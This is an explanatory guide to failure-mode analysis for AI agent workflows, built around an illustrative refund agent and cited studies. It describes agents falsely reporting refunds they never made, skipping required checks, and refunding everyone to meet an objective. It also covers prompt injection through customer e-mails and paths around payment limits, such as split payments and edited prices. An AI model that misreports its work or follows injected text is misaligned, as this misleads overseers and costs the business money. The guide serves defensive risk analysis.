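# Failure-Mode Analysis Before Deploying AI Agent Workflows

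## What is a failure-mode analysis, and why does an AI agent need one?

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for working out how each part of a system could fail, and what would follow, before the system is used. A team lists the parts, or the steps if the system is a work process. For each one, the team records the ways it could fail, the causes and consequences, and whatever would prevent or reveal the failure. Engineers have used FMEA on spacecraft and cars, and hospitals use it to examine how they dispense medicines. The method now also applies to AI agents, which are systems in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a database query, a payment or an e-mail. An agentic workflow is a business process in which one or more agents perform steps, together with the data, tools and people involved.

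### Where the method comes from and how it works

Accounts of the method's origin differ. *FMEA*, from the American Society for Quality (ASQ), credits the US military in the 1940s. *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)*, from Australia's national research agency, CSIRO, identifies the original document as MIL-P-1629, a 1949 military procedure. The Reliability Analysis Center's *Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1993) credits NASA instead, but NASA did not exist until 1958, so the military account is probably right. NASA certainly adopted the method, and its *Procedure for Failure Mode, Effects, and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1966) gave the Apollo programme its guidelines. The C in FMECA stands for "criticality", a ranking of failures by severity and frequency. According to CSIRO, Ford brought the method into car-making in the mid-1970s.

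Most later guides follow the US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), and its definitions are still useful. A failure mode is the way in which a failure is observed. The cause is whatever produced the failure, such as a design defect or a misused part, and the effect is what the failure does to the operation of the system. Distinguishing mode from cause takes some practice, but it matters because one mode can have several causes, each with its own remedy. The Reliability Analysis Center gives the example of a transistor with a cracked chip. The crack is the cause, and the open circuit that an engineer measures from outside is the failure mode. A control, in the wider sense now common, is anything that prevents a cause, reveals a failure or limits its effect.

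A failure-mode analysis follows a set order. The team defines the system, states what would count as a failure, and draws a diagram of how the parts depend on one another. It then uses a short checklist to examine whether each part could operate too early, fail to operate when it should, operate intermittently, fail to stop, lose its output, or give a degraded output. For each failure mode, the team traces the effects from the part to the assembly around it to the whole system. It judges the worst consequence, records how anyone would notice the failure and what would compensate for it, and proposes a change to the design. The team scores and ranks the failure modes afterwards.

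Each failure mode gets one row on a worksheet. The example below shows one row vertically, for an input buffer, the memory where a program keeps incoming readings until it can process them. The situation, detection and compensation come from NASA's guidance on FMEA for software; the effects and corrective action are illustrative.

| Worksheet column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Part and function | Input buffer: holds readings from 40 sources, which send in turn |
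| Failure mode | Readings disappear before the program has processed them |
| Cause | Half the sources drop out, the rest send twice as often, and new readings overwrite old ones |
| Effect on the part | A gap in the stored readings |
| Effect one level up | A calculation runs on a missing or outdated value |
| Effect on the whole system | The operator sees, and may act on, a wrong figure |
| Detection | A software check marks readings from that moment as unreliable |
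| Compensation | Read again, use another source, or estimate from earlier readings |
| Corrective action | Enlarge the buffer to cope with the doubled rate |

The buffer still works as designed, but the rate of arrival has changed. Software typically fails this way, without anything breaking, which is one reason the method needed adapting. The 1980 standard excludes software. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, explains in its guide to computer safety for reusable launch vehicles that hardware wears out, so engineers have records of how each kind of part fails, but they often have no such experience to draw on for software. Analysts therefore work from general classes of error, such as calculation, data, interface or logic errors, and usually judge only how severe a failure would be, not how likely.

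Adapting the analysis to a work process means examining steps instead of parts. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *QI Essentials Toolkit* (2017) does this for dispensing medicines. In one entry, a doctor cancels a medicine, but the patient may still receive it because their drawer on the ward already holds a 24-hour supply. The remedy is to collect cancelled medicines twice a day. An agentic workflow is both software and a work process, so its analysis has to borrow from both traditions.

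### The parts of an agentic workflow

An invented retailer, whose details and figures are all illustrative, uses an AI agent to handle refund requests. The agent handles 1,000 cases a day, taking about eight steps for each. It runs on one model hosted by an outside provider and may refund up to $200 without a person's approval.

The model takes in text and produces text. Its instructions, which the retailer's staff wrote in plain language, set out the refund policy. Memory holds notes from earlier steps and earlier cases. The tools let the agent query the order database, send an e-mail and make a payment. The data sources include the customer's message and the courier's delivery record. Credentials are the keys or tokens that prove the agent's identity to other systems and carry its permissions. The people involved are the customer, the supervisor who approves anything above $200, and the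 staff who sort out mistakes.

Ordinary software joins these parts in a loop. Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The software passes the message and the instructions to the model, which produces a request to look up the order. The software runs the query and adds the result to the model's input. The model uses that result to produce its next request, perhaps for the delivery record or a photograph of the damage. The loop continues until the agent pays, refuses or hands the case to a person. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, describe the same cycle in general terms, in which the model interprets a goal, plans, calls tools, observes the results and revises what it does.

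Some processes that use a language model don't have this loop. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes agents from "LLM workflows", pipelines in which a programmer has fixed the order of the steps. An ordinary process FMEA suits a fixed pipeline fairly well, although an error in one step can still cascade through the rest.

### What the loop changes for the analyst

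A hospital team can write down the steps of dispensing in order, but no such list exists in advance for the refund agent. If the agent had six tools and could call any of them at each of eight steps, there would be 6⁸, or 1,679,616, possible sequences, which is too many to work through. The Department of Defense offers a method for systems that are too complex to analyse part by part or whose parts the designers have not yet settled. The analyst lists the system's functions and asks how the output of each could fail. Checking six tools against the six conditions on the checklist makes 36 questions, a manageable number. For the payment tool, "too early" means a refund before the parcel is back, and "fails to stop" means a second refund for the same kettle.

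This list will miss failures that arise from a combination of calls, each harmless by itself. CSIRO similarly criticizes FMEA in general because a bottom-up method does not detect complex system-level failures. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) addresses that gap by looking for hazards in how the parts of a system control each other.

The same request can also lead an agent to act differently on different days, because models usually choose their words with some randomness and the surrounding text and data vary. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance from five governments in 2026, also makes this point. The worksheet therefore needs to include likelihood, which software analysts had largely dropped. A conventional program with a fault will generally fail whenever the same input arrives in the same circumstances, but an agent might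 handle a type of case correctly 999 times and fail on the thousandth. At 1,000 such cases a day, that is about one failure a day, yet a trial of 20 cases would miss it 98% of the time (0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.98).

Well-built software keeps its commands separate from the data it handles, but a language model receives both as text in one stream. It can therefore treat a sentence in a customer's e-mail ("approve this refund without checks") as though the retailer had written it. This is called prompt injection. Because of it, every source of text the agent reads is a possible cause of a wrong action, including product reviews and delivery notes that nobody thought of as part of the controls.

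Finally, an agent's errors can spread into other systems. An agent that misunderstands a retailer's refund policy wrongly sends money, whereas a chatbot would only misinform the customer. The analyst therefore has to trace the error through the payment system, the accounts and the stock records. Whether the retailer can undo it depends almost entirely on those systems rather than on the model.

Li and colleagues collected 1,196 failure episodes from public software projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code and report faults. They attributed 51.7% to the agent's behaviour, 47.5% to outside conditions and 0.8% to a mixture. The most common single type, at 26.3%, was the failure of an external tool or interface. The retailer should not expect the same proportions, because developers noticed and chose to report these faults, and a mistaken refund that nobody noticed would seldom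 appear among them. Still, so many failures were attributed to outside conditions that an analysis of the model alone would be hard to defend.

A failure's symptom does not identify its cause. Li and colleagues give three possible explanations for a single failed tool call: the model supplied a wrong argument, the outside service was down, or the service returned a malformed reply that the agent failed to check. A better prompt might help with a wrong argument but would do nothing about a service outage.

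### Five kinds of failure

The retailer's analysis has to cover five kinds of failure. The model may produce a wrong output, such as reading a 30-day return limit as 60 days. The provider that hosts the model may become unavailable, leaving the day's cases in a queue. An integration (a connection between the agent and another system) may be faulty and return last week's record from the order database. Someone may obtain the agent's credentials and use its permissions. Finally, the agent may pursue its objective in a way nobody intended. If told to reduce complaints, for example, it might refund everyone who asks.

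The boundaries are not sharp. For example, if a provider outage interrupts a case halfway, a badly written integration can send the same payment again.

### How it differs from capability testing and threat modelling

A capability test measures what a model can do by giving it a set of tasks and counting how many it gets right. If the refund model decides 98% of test cases correctly, that number belongs in the worksheet as evidence of how often one failure mode occurs. It doesn't measure whether anybody notices the errors in the other 2%, how much money is paid out because of them, or whether any of it is recovered. A model with a high score can also reason correctly from an outdated database record and still reach the wrong decision.

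In threat modelling, analysts start with an attacker and consider who might want to misuse the system, what they want and which routes are open to them. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with a part of the system and how it could fail, whether or not there is an attacker. In 1980 the Department of Defense had a separate procedure for analysing damage from hostile weapons, which built on the completed FMEA.

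The separation is harder to keep with agents. "The agent pays someone who is not entitled to a refund" is one failure mode, and its causes include both a misread policy and a planted instruction. The immediate effect is the same, and the $200 limit applies to both. The retailer can estimate the rate of misreadings from a sample of cases, but an attacker who finds wording that works will keep sending it until someone stops it, so past frequency is a poor guide to future attacks. It therefore seems sensible to include hostile causes on the worksheet and use a threat model to fill in those lines. Microsoft proposes a similar arrangement for its list of agent failures, which covers both security failures (a loss of confidentiality, availability or integrity) and safety failures that harm users or society. It recommends that engineers add the list to their existing threat modelling and that security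 staff use it as a guide when probing a system before launch.

### When to do it, and who takes part

The Department of Defense wanted the analysis to begin as soon as preliminary design information was available. It also admitted that such analyses had done little to improve designs, chiefly because they came too late and analysts worked in isolation. NASA notes that early in a software project the low-level components are partly conjecture, but by the time they are known, changes are often too expensive. A good time to analyze an agent is after the team has sketched its tools and data sources but before anyone has granted it permissions. ASQ recommends an FMEA when an existing process is put to a new use, which is close to what happens when an agent takes over refunds from clerks.

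No one person knows enough to do this alone. The process owner, the manager responsible for refunds, decides what counts as a failure and which losses the business can bear. Engineers know how the tools behave when they break, and security staff know what each credential gives access to. The people who do the work now are the easiest to forget. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement gives the example of hospital couriers, who carry medicines from the pharmacy to the ward and may know about things along the way that staff at either end don't. Similarly, the retailer's refund clerks may know that the warehouse marks parcels as received a day before anyone opens them, which no system diagram would show.

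NASA calls the software version of the analysis time-consuming and tedious. *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis for applications on AWS* (Ruiz, 2026), a guide for teams that build on Amazon's cloud service, allows four to six weeks to introduce the method across an organisation's development teams. After launch, the team still has to update the worksheet whenever the agent's design changes. Rewording an instruction, adding a tool or letting the provider install a new version of the model may not look like a design change, but any of these can make a previously correct line of the worksheet wrong.

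## How do you map what an agent can read and do, and who authorises it?

A failure-mode analysis starts from a list of parts, and most of an agent's parts are connections to something else: text that comes in, actions that go out, and the permissions behind them. Each connection on the map becomes a row in the worksheet, and the map shows which failures could reach money or private data. *Securing Agentic AI*, guidance from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA), suggests mapping the workflow for a related purpose, to find points an attacker could exploit.

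### Drawing the map

The team first decides where the process starts and ends. The retailer's process starts when a customer's message arrives. If the accounts system posts each refund overnight, the process continues after the agent pays, because a wrong refund becomes a wrong entry in the books. A workable rule is to include every system the agent's credentials can open and every system that acts on what the agent produces. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), points out that an agent that operates a computer through its screen can do anything a person could do there. The boundary is then whatever the logged-in account can reach, and the analyst learns very little from a list of the agent's tools.

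Next, the team lists every source the agent reads and everyone who can write to each source, because any of those writers could attempt prompt injection. A database that only employees can open may still contain text from outsiders, such as delivery notes customers type at checkout. The agent's instructions and memory belong on this list too.

For each tool, the team records the effect (read, write, send, pay or delete) and whether the organisation could undo it. An agent that books a meeting at the wrong time can rebook it, as IMDA notes, but nobody can reliably recall an e-mail to an outsider. Dayos, a business automation company whose case IMDA describes, scored each type of IT support request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer and needs an engineer's approval to act on another 30%.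 It does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos puts password resets in the first group because they are fully reversible. The password can be changed again, but if the agent resets it for an impostor, the organisation cannot take back what the impostor has already read. The analyst should therefore judge whether the organisation can undo the consequences of a change as well as the change itself.

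The fourth list covers credentials and what each one permits. The receiving system's settings are a better source for this than the design document, which records what someone intended. A test is better still, and IMDA recommends attempting forbidden actions before launch to see whether the restrictions work. The standard is least privilege, which means giving the agent only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them. IMDA adds that nobody should be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. Excess permissions matter even if the agent never uses them, because an intruder who steals the credential gets all of them.

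Finally, the team marks each authorisation point, where a person or a system decides whether an action may go ahead, and records whether a person, the model's instructions or the receiving system enforces the decision. These controls are not equally strong. A model will usually follow the instruction "Never refund more than $200 without approval", but it cannot bypass the same rule when the payment system enforces it. IMDA prefers system-level limits for this reason, and warns that an agent may bypass or "forget" a rule in its prompt.

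Before each monthly payroll run at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company, the human resources director issues the agent a credential that sets which employee records it may use and the largest total it may transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits, but the agent might still pay the wrong employee within them.

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that designers or operators, never the agent, decide when an action needs human approval. An instruction such as "Ask a supervisor if the case looks unusual" doesn't follow this recommendation, because the model decides what is unusual. The map should also record what happens when nobody answers a request for approval. IMDA advises denying the action by default.

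### The refund agent in full

The table below applies these steps to the retailer's refund agent. Every detail is illustrative, and the design deliberately includes several weaknesses that mapping should reveal.

| Part | What the agent does with it | Who else can put text there | What the credential permits | What authorises the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer e-mails and photographs | Reads them | Anyone who knows the address | Reading the whole support mailbox | Nothing; every message reaches the model |
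| Order database | Looks up orders | Customers (delivery notes), warehouse staff, the website | Reading and changing any customer's orders | The database checks the credential, but not which case the agent is handling |
| Courier's delivery record | Reads it | Drivers, and recipients who leave comments | Reading records of the retailer's parcels | The courier's system checks the credential |
| Refund policy, in the model's instructions | Reads it at every step | Two managers | None; the software inserts the text | Either manager can change it alone |
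| Memory | Reads and writes notes on cases | Nobody directly, but notes may repeat customers' words | Reading and changing all notes | Nothing |
| Payment interface | Pays refunds, which are hard to recover | The payment provider, in its replies | Refunds on any order, to any card or bank account | The interface rejects a payment above the order's recorded price, or above $200 without a supervisor's code |
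| Outgoing mail | Sends messages, which it cannot recall | The mail service, in its replies | Writing to any address in the retailer's name | Only the instructions, which tell the model to write to the customer concerned |
| Supervisor | Asks for approval above $200 | The supervisor, in comments | Not applicable | The supervisor, who reads a summary that the agent wrote |

The payment interface enforces the $200 limit, so it holds whatever the model has misunderstood. However, the limit applies to each payment separately, so the agent could refund a $600 television in three payments of $200 without a supervisor hearing about it. If the agent made one payment in each of its 1,000 daily cases, it could pay out up to $200,000 a day without approval. The total could be higher, because nothing in the table limits the agent to one payment per case. The 30-day limit on returns is weaker than the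 payment limit because it exists only in the instructions.

### Tracing paths through the map

A row can look acceptable and still be part of a dangerous path. To find such paths, the analyst needs to know what kind of data each part handles. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes three labels, illustrated with a calendar agent. The capability label records whether a tool can read, write or execute, the confidentiality label whether data is sensitive, and the trust label whether someone has verified a tool's output. A label can also be "unsure". The paper proposes making such labels compulsory in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to tools and data sources. MCP currently offers only minimal, optional annotations, so for now the retailer has to assign the labels itself.

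In the refund agent, customer e-mails are untrusted and private. The order database is private, and all of it is trusted except the delivery notes. The refund policy is trusted. Memory is untrusted because a note can contain whatever a customer wrote. The payment interface and outgoing mail have effects outside the company.

The analyst then looks for paths from untrusted text to a consequential action, and from private data to an outside recipient. There are too many sequences of tool calls to check one by one, so the analyst cautiously assumes that anything the model has read could influence anything it does later, and checks pairs of sources and actions instead. The refund agent has five sources and four actions that change something (paying, sending mail, changing an order and writing a note), which makes 20 pairs.

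Under this assumption, every payment counts as the result of untrusted text, because every refund case begins with a customer's e-mail. A rule against such payments would therefore stop the agent from working. Some researchers try to track more precisely which text influenced which action. A simpler option for the retailer is to add checks that no e-mail can affect. For example, the payment interface could refund only the original card and reject any payment that takes the total refunded above the price paid.

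Doshi and colleagues argue that the risks come less from individual tool calls than from how tools, data and context combine. They cite a GitHub case in which planted instructions caused an agent to read private files and publish their contents in a public part of the site. Coding agents ordinarily read files and publish changes, so a reviewer who approved the tools one at a time could reasonably have accepted both and would have missed the leak.

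For the refund agent, the riskiest path is probably the one from a customer's e-mail to the payment interface. Anyone can send an e-mail, the credential allows payment to any bank account, and below $200 only the model decides whether to pay. The second riskiest is probably the path from the order database to outgoing mail. The agent might send a customer's name and address to a stranger who asks for "a copy of my recent orders", or to an honest customer if the model looks up the wrong account.

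A check offers little protection if the agent can edit the record that the check uses. The payment interface compares each refund with the price in the order database, but the agent's credential can change that price. If the lookup tool passes on whatever database command the model writes, the agent could raise the price of a $20 kettle to $200 and then refund $200. The payment interface would approve the refund, as designed, because the amount matches the recorded price.

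A false claim in one case can also affect later ones. If the agent saves a customer's claim that "damaged goods never need a photograph" as a note, it may apply that rule to later customers. The supervisor can be misled too, because they see only the agent's summary of a large refund, and an e-mail that misleads the agent will probably distort that summary. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* recommends building approval requests from the actual tool calls rather than the agent's description of them. The supervisor would then see the amount and the receiving account as the payment interface will receive them. It is still worth testing before launch whether supervisors would notice a mistake.

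Doshi and colleagues sort the resulting rules into four groups, and software outside the agent checks each call against the rules. The retailer might block mail that would send one customer's data to someone else. It might require exactly one confirmation message after each payment, and allow that message without review if it follows a fixed template. A person would confirm anything the labels leave uncertain, such as a forwarded photo that may show someone's address.

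### Permissions that pass through other agents and services

An agent may be able to do things through connected agents that its own credentials do not allow. In one invented scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an agent sorts customer support tickets and looks up account information. The organisation adds a scheduling component from another company and gives it broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over the component, and the agent continues to rely on permissions that the system checked only once. The attacker then reaches connected agents that handle billing and refunds, a route that a map of the ticket agent alone would not have shown.

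In another of its scenarios, an employee outside the privileged IT group asks an agent that installs security updates to "clean up the firewall logs" as well. The agent deletes them, because its own permissions allow it. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program induced to use its permissions for someone who lacks them. So at each connection the analyst should ask whether the receiving system checks the agent's permissions or those of the person who made the request. The analyst should also ask whether the system checks them only once at start-up or at every call. The Directorate recommends checking at every call.

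Suppose the retailer later adds a marketing agent that can ask the refund agent for goodwill payments. The list of payment credentials stays the same, but anyone who can get text to the marketing agent, perhaps by writing a product review, now has a path to the payment interface.

### Singapore's Agentic Risk and Capability Framework

A team mapping its first agent may not know which risks to look for. The Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) Framework provides a ready-made list. The Responsible AI team at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, developed it with other parts of government, including the Cyber Security Agency, according to GovTech's *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework*.

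*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) describes a framework that examines an agent's components, design and capabilities. The components are the model, instructions, tools and memory. The design covers how several agents fit together, what roles and access they have, and how people monitor them. Capabilities are the actions the system can take on its own, such as executing code or making business transactions.

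The focus on capabilities rather than individual tools is unusual. Several search tools from different companies do much the same thing, while a single GitHub connection lets an agent both read proposed changes and add code. Rules for each tool would be too detailed and would soon go out of date. Capabilities are also easier for people without technical training to discuss. The refund agent's declared capabilities would be "business transactions", because it pays customers, and "official communication", because it writes to them in the retailer's name without review.

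Each capability corresponds to entries in a shared risk register. Each entry must link one element of the system to a way of failing (a fault in the agent, outside manipulation, or a faulty tool or resource) and to a resulting harm. The team scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and must apply controls to those that reach the organisation's minimum scores. Khoo and colleagues work through two hypothetical systems. For a research assistant, 38 risks applied and 10 reached the minimum scores, leading to 17 controls. For an agent that builds web applications, 48 risks applied and 25 reached the minimum scores.

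The second system has riskier capabilities, but part of the difference arises because its invented owner set a lower minimum for likelihood, 3 instead of 4. Because the minimums are separate, a risk with the highest possible impact but a likelihood of 2 would drop off the list under the research assistant's settings. A retailer using this method would probably want an exception for failures it could not tolerate even once.

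The register also covers only one element at a time. Khoo and colleagues class risks that arise from two or more interacting capabilities as residual, meaning they may remain after the controls are in place. The change in the kettle's price before the refund is one such risk, so the register can suggest rows for the map but cannot replace tracing the paths. Khoo and colleagues had not yet evaluated the framework empirically when they published it.

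In practice, developers fill in a short form declaring their system's capabilities, risks and controls, and a central team checks it. *ARCvisor* (Foo, Khoo and Lee, 2025) presents an open-source web tool that produces a risk report from such a declaration, so the report can't be more complete than what the developers declare.

### An inventory that includes the words

Software teams often keep a bill of materials, a list of the components and versions in a program. Microsoft recommends one for every deployed agent, covering the plugins, MCP servers (programs that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol), prompt templates and tool descriptions as well as the code. A tool description is the text given to the model to explain what a tool is for, so changing it can alter what the agent does even if the code stays the same. Suppose the supplier of the retailer's payment tool changes "refunds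 an order" to "refunds an order; use when a customer is unhappy". The agent may start to issue refunds more often, and a conventional bill of materials would show no change. Microsoft advises locking each component to a specific version and treating descriptions as code, so someone reviews every edit.

The agents themselves need an inventory too. IMDA recommends giving each agent its own identity, tied to a responsible person, department or supervising agent, and managing all of them in one place. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends regularly comparing the agent register with the agents that are running and denying access to any that aren't on it. Otherwise, a forgotten agent from an abandoned trial may keep its permissions for years.

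### What maps miss

Some connections never appear on a diagram because nobody designed them, such as those created by credentials left on disk. If a developer saves a database password in a file during testing and forgets about it, an agent that can read files or run code on that machine has the password's permissions as well as its own. When people rushed to install OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform launched in January 2026, more than 1,800 installations leaked keys and other credentials within the first week, according to Microsoft. The analyst can log in as the agent and search the machine for keys to see what the agent could find.

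Inherited permissions are easier to overlook because each decision behind them was reasonable. The refund agent only needs to look orders up, but it can also change them because the retailer copied its access from the refund clerks, who sometimes correct an address. The right question for each permission is which step of the task would fail without it.

Undocumented interfaces can affect both what an agent does and what it reads. Khoo and colleagues' register includes the risk that an agent misuses an unfamiliar interface, particularly one built in-house to no common standard. An old interface can also bring in text that nobody has listed. For example, the order database might import a spreadsheet from the warehouse every night, so anyone who can edit the spreadsheet can also write to the database. Access logs or warehouse staff may reveal arrangements like this.

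An approval can also remain in force after the thing it covers has changed. IMDA describes two ways that Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, deals with this. Permission to edit files expires at the end of each session. Permission to run a command can be permanent, but the system asks for approval again if a later command fits the approved pattern but looks riskier, for example if it fetches the usual web page and also writes a file. The retailer needs a similar rule for its tools. It may have approved the payment interface when refunds could go only to the original card. If the provider later adds bank transfers under the same tool name, the old approval and credential will cover them too, unless someone has to review the change.

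## How often is the model wrong, and which errors matter?

Once the map shows where a model's mistakes could lead, the worksheet needs an estimate of how often each kind of mistake happens. A single accuracy figure isn't enough, because it counts a misstated delivery date and a refund sent to the wrong person as one error each.

### Sorting errors by consequence

The most familiar error is a wrong fact, such as a misstated return limit. The retailer can usually correct the statement but may still have to pay for the mistake. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline's policy did not allow this, and a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages.

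An agent can also act on its mistake. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) judges the severity of a failure by how widely the harm could spread, whether anyone could reverse it, how independently the agent was acting, and whether anyone would notice in time. These criteria separate errors that look alike in a log. An agent might pick the wrong tool and pay a refund when it should have asked for a photograph. It might also pick the right tool but pass it a wrong argument (input value), and so refund $18 on somebody else's order. The retailer's payment interface would reject an amount above the order's price, but it would accept a plausible refund on the wrong order.

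An agent's errors in choosing tools may be easier to spot than its errors in the arguments it passes to them. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) compared 1,140 runs by six models on 19 tasks. Models succeeded 90.2% of the time when their sequence of tool calls was stable from run to run, and 61.2% of the time when it varied. Variation in the arguments was not significantly related to success. Much of that variation was probably harmless, such as two wordings of the same search. Variation is less likely to be harmless in a payment, where the amount and the order number are either right or wrong.

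An agent can reach the correct result while skipping a required check. If it refunds the right customer without confirming who they are, nothing looks wrong until an impostor asks for a refund. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) looked for such cases in tau-bench, a customer service simulation in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes a database. The benchmark counts a task as a success if the database ends up in the right state. Depending on the model and the type of task, between 27% and 78% of these successes involved a breach of procedure, such as breaking a policy or misreporting a price. The range is rough because a language model made those judgements and the count includes misstatements as well as skipped checks. It still suggests that the retailer should examine how the agent reached a result as well as the result itself.

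Finally, an agent may report work that it has not done. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline agent that told a customer it had processed a $686 refund when the database had no record of one. Advani analysed 9,876 runs by eight families of models on tau2-bench, the successor to tau-bench. Among the failed runs, the agent falsely claimed success in 45% of airline cases and 47% of retail cases, but in only 3% of telecom cases, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. The telecom tasks differ in other ways too, so the check may not explain the whole gap. For the retailer, a false report of a refund is easy to reverse but hard to notice, because the customer stops asking and waits for the money. Software could catch most of these false reports by comparing each confirmation e-mail with the payment record.

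### From steps to cases

Suppose the refund agent gets each of its eight steps right 99% of the time, and that its errors are independent. The chance that all eight steps are right is 0.99⁸, or about 92.3%. About 77 of the day's 1,000 cases would contain an error.

The result depends heavily on the per-step success rate. At 98% per step, 149 cases would go wrong, and at 99.9%, eight would. A team that misjudges the per-step rate by one percentage point can misestimate the number of failed cases by a factor of two. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) found a similar effect when it multiplied models' confidence levels for each step together to predict the outcome of a whole run. The typical gap between confidence and actual success grew from 0.16–0.20 for single steps to 0.36–0.53 for whole runs.

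The errors are also probably not independent. A confusing order, with two parcels and a partial refund already paid, can cause errors at several steps. At 99% accuracy per step, there would be ten bad cases per 1,000 if all the errors fell in the same cases, and 80 if no case had more than one error. The estimate of 77 is therefore close to the maximum, and the actual number would be lower if errors cluster.

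One error also makes later errors more likely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers planted wrong outputs in a model's history and its later accuracy fell. These later errors occur in cases that have already gone wrong, so they may not add much to the number of bad cases, but they can make those cases worse. For example, a small misreading at the second step may lead to a wrong payment by the eighth.

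If the agent noticed and repaired half of its errors, the effective step rate would be 99.5% and the number of bad cases would fall to 39. But the evidence suggests that agents don't do this reliably without help. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that models asked to correct their reasoning without outside feedback do not reliably improve it and sometimes make it worse. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs, mostly question-answering tasks. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. The sample excludes runs in which an agent recovered, and a language model annotated the runs without a human check. Even so, the study gives the retailer a reason not to count on the agent to notice that a delivery record contradicts the customer's story.

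Wang and colleagues also cite tests in which agents flagged an explicit tool error in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%. Agents are therefore most likely to recover from errors that ordinary software would also catch.

Errors need not compound, however. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) completed a million-step task without errors by dividing the work into the smallest possible pieces, so that an agent handled one at a time. Refund cases are harder to divide because the right next step depends on what the customer has written. The eight-step product is therefore a reasonable first estimate for a design meeting, but for the worksheet it is better to measure whole cases directly.

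### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University set out to measure what an accuracy score leaves out. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA consists of 165 questions that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. The second benchmark was the airline section of tau-bench, whose tasks include refunds and cancellations. They used only 26 of its 50 tasks because an earlier audit had found mistakes in the other 24.

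Each model attempted every task five times under the same conditions. Where possible, the researchers set the model's temperature to zero, which removes the deliberate randomness from its choice of words. They then varied the conditions:

- GPT-4o, another language model, rewrote each instruction in five casual versions, with typos and abbreviations.
- Software altered the format of the tools, for example by renaming fields and turning 14:00 into 2:00 PM.
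- Software also injected faults into tool calls with probability 0.2, mostly timeouts, server errors and refusals because of too many requests.

After each task, the model rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o checked the records for broken rules and rated how serious each violation was.

The researchers calculated twelve measures from these runs, in four dimensions. Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way each time, and robustness is how well it copes with changed conditions. Predictability is whether its confidence matches its results. Safety here covers only how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm follows. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

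| Dimension | Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed, averaged over tasks |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often each action occurs |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of edits needed to turn one run's sequence into another's |
| Consistency | Resources | e⁻ᵛ, where v is the average ratio of standard deviation to mean for costs such as time and money |
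| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with injected faults ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Robustness | Tool formats | Accuracy with altered formats ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Robustness | Wording | Accuracy with reworded instructions ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Chance that a successful task received higher confidence than a failed one (0.5 is guesswork) |
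| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure) |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule |
| Safety | Harm | 1 minus the average weight of the worst breach, among tasks that had one (low 0.25, medium 0.5, high 1) |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, where the Brier score measures predictability. Safety has a separate score because an average would hide a rare but severe failure. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the breach rate and the average severity. An agent that breaks a rule in 5% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.5, scores 1 − 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975.

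Outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which a task succeeds. A task that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36, and a task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, so a high score doesn't mean the agent is usually right. Suppose a retailer has two refund agents that each get 80% of cases right. One handles four types of case perfectly and always fails on a fifth, so it scores 1, and the retailer can send the fifth type to a clerk. The other has an 80% chance of success on every case, so it scores 0.36, and the retailer can't safely leave any type of case to it.

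An early version of the study calculated outcome consistency wrongly, giving zero to any task whose runs disagreed at all, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. *New Paper*, which Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan published with the preprint, therefore reports outdated consistency figures of 30% to 75%. On the corrected tracker, outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. The least accurate agent gets only 16.7% of tasks right but scores 0.80 because it fails so consistently.

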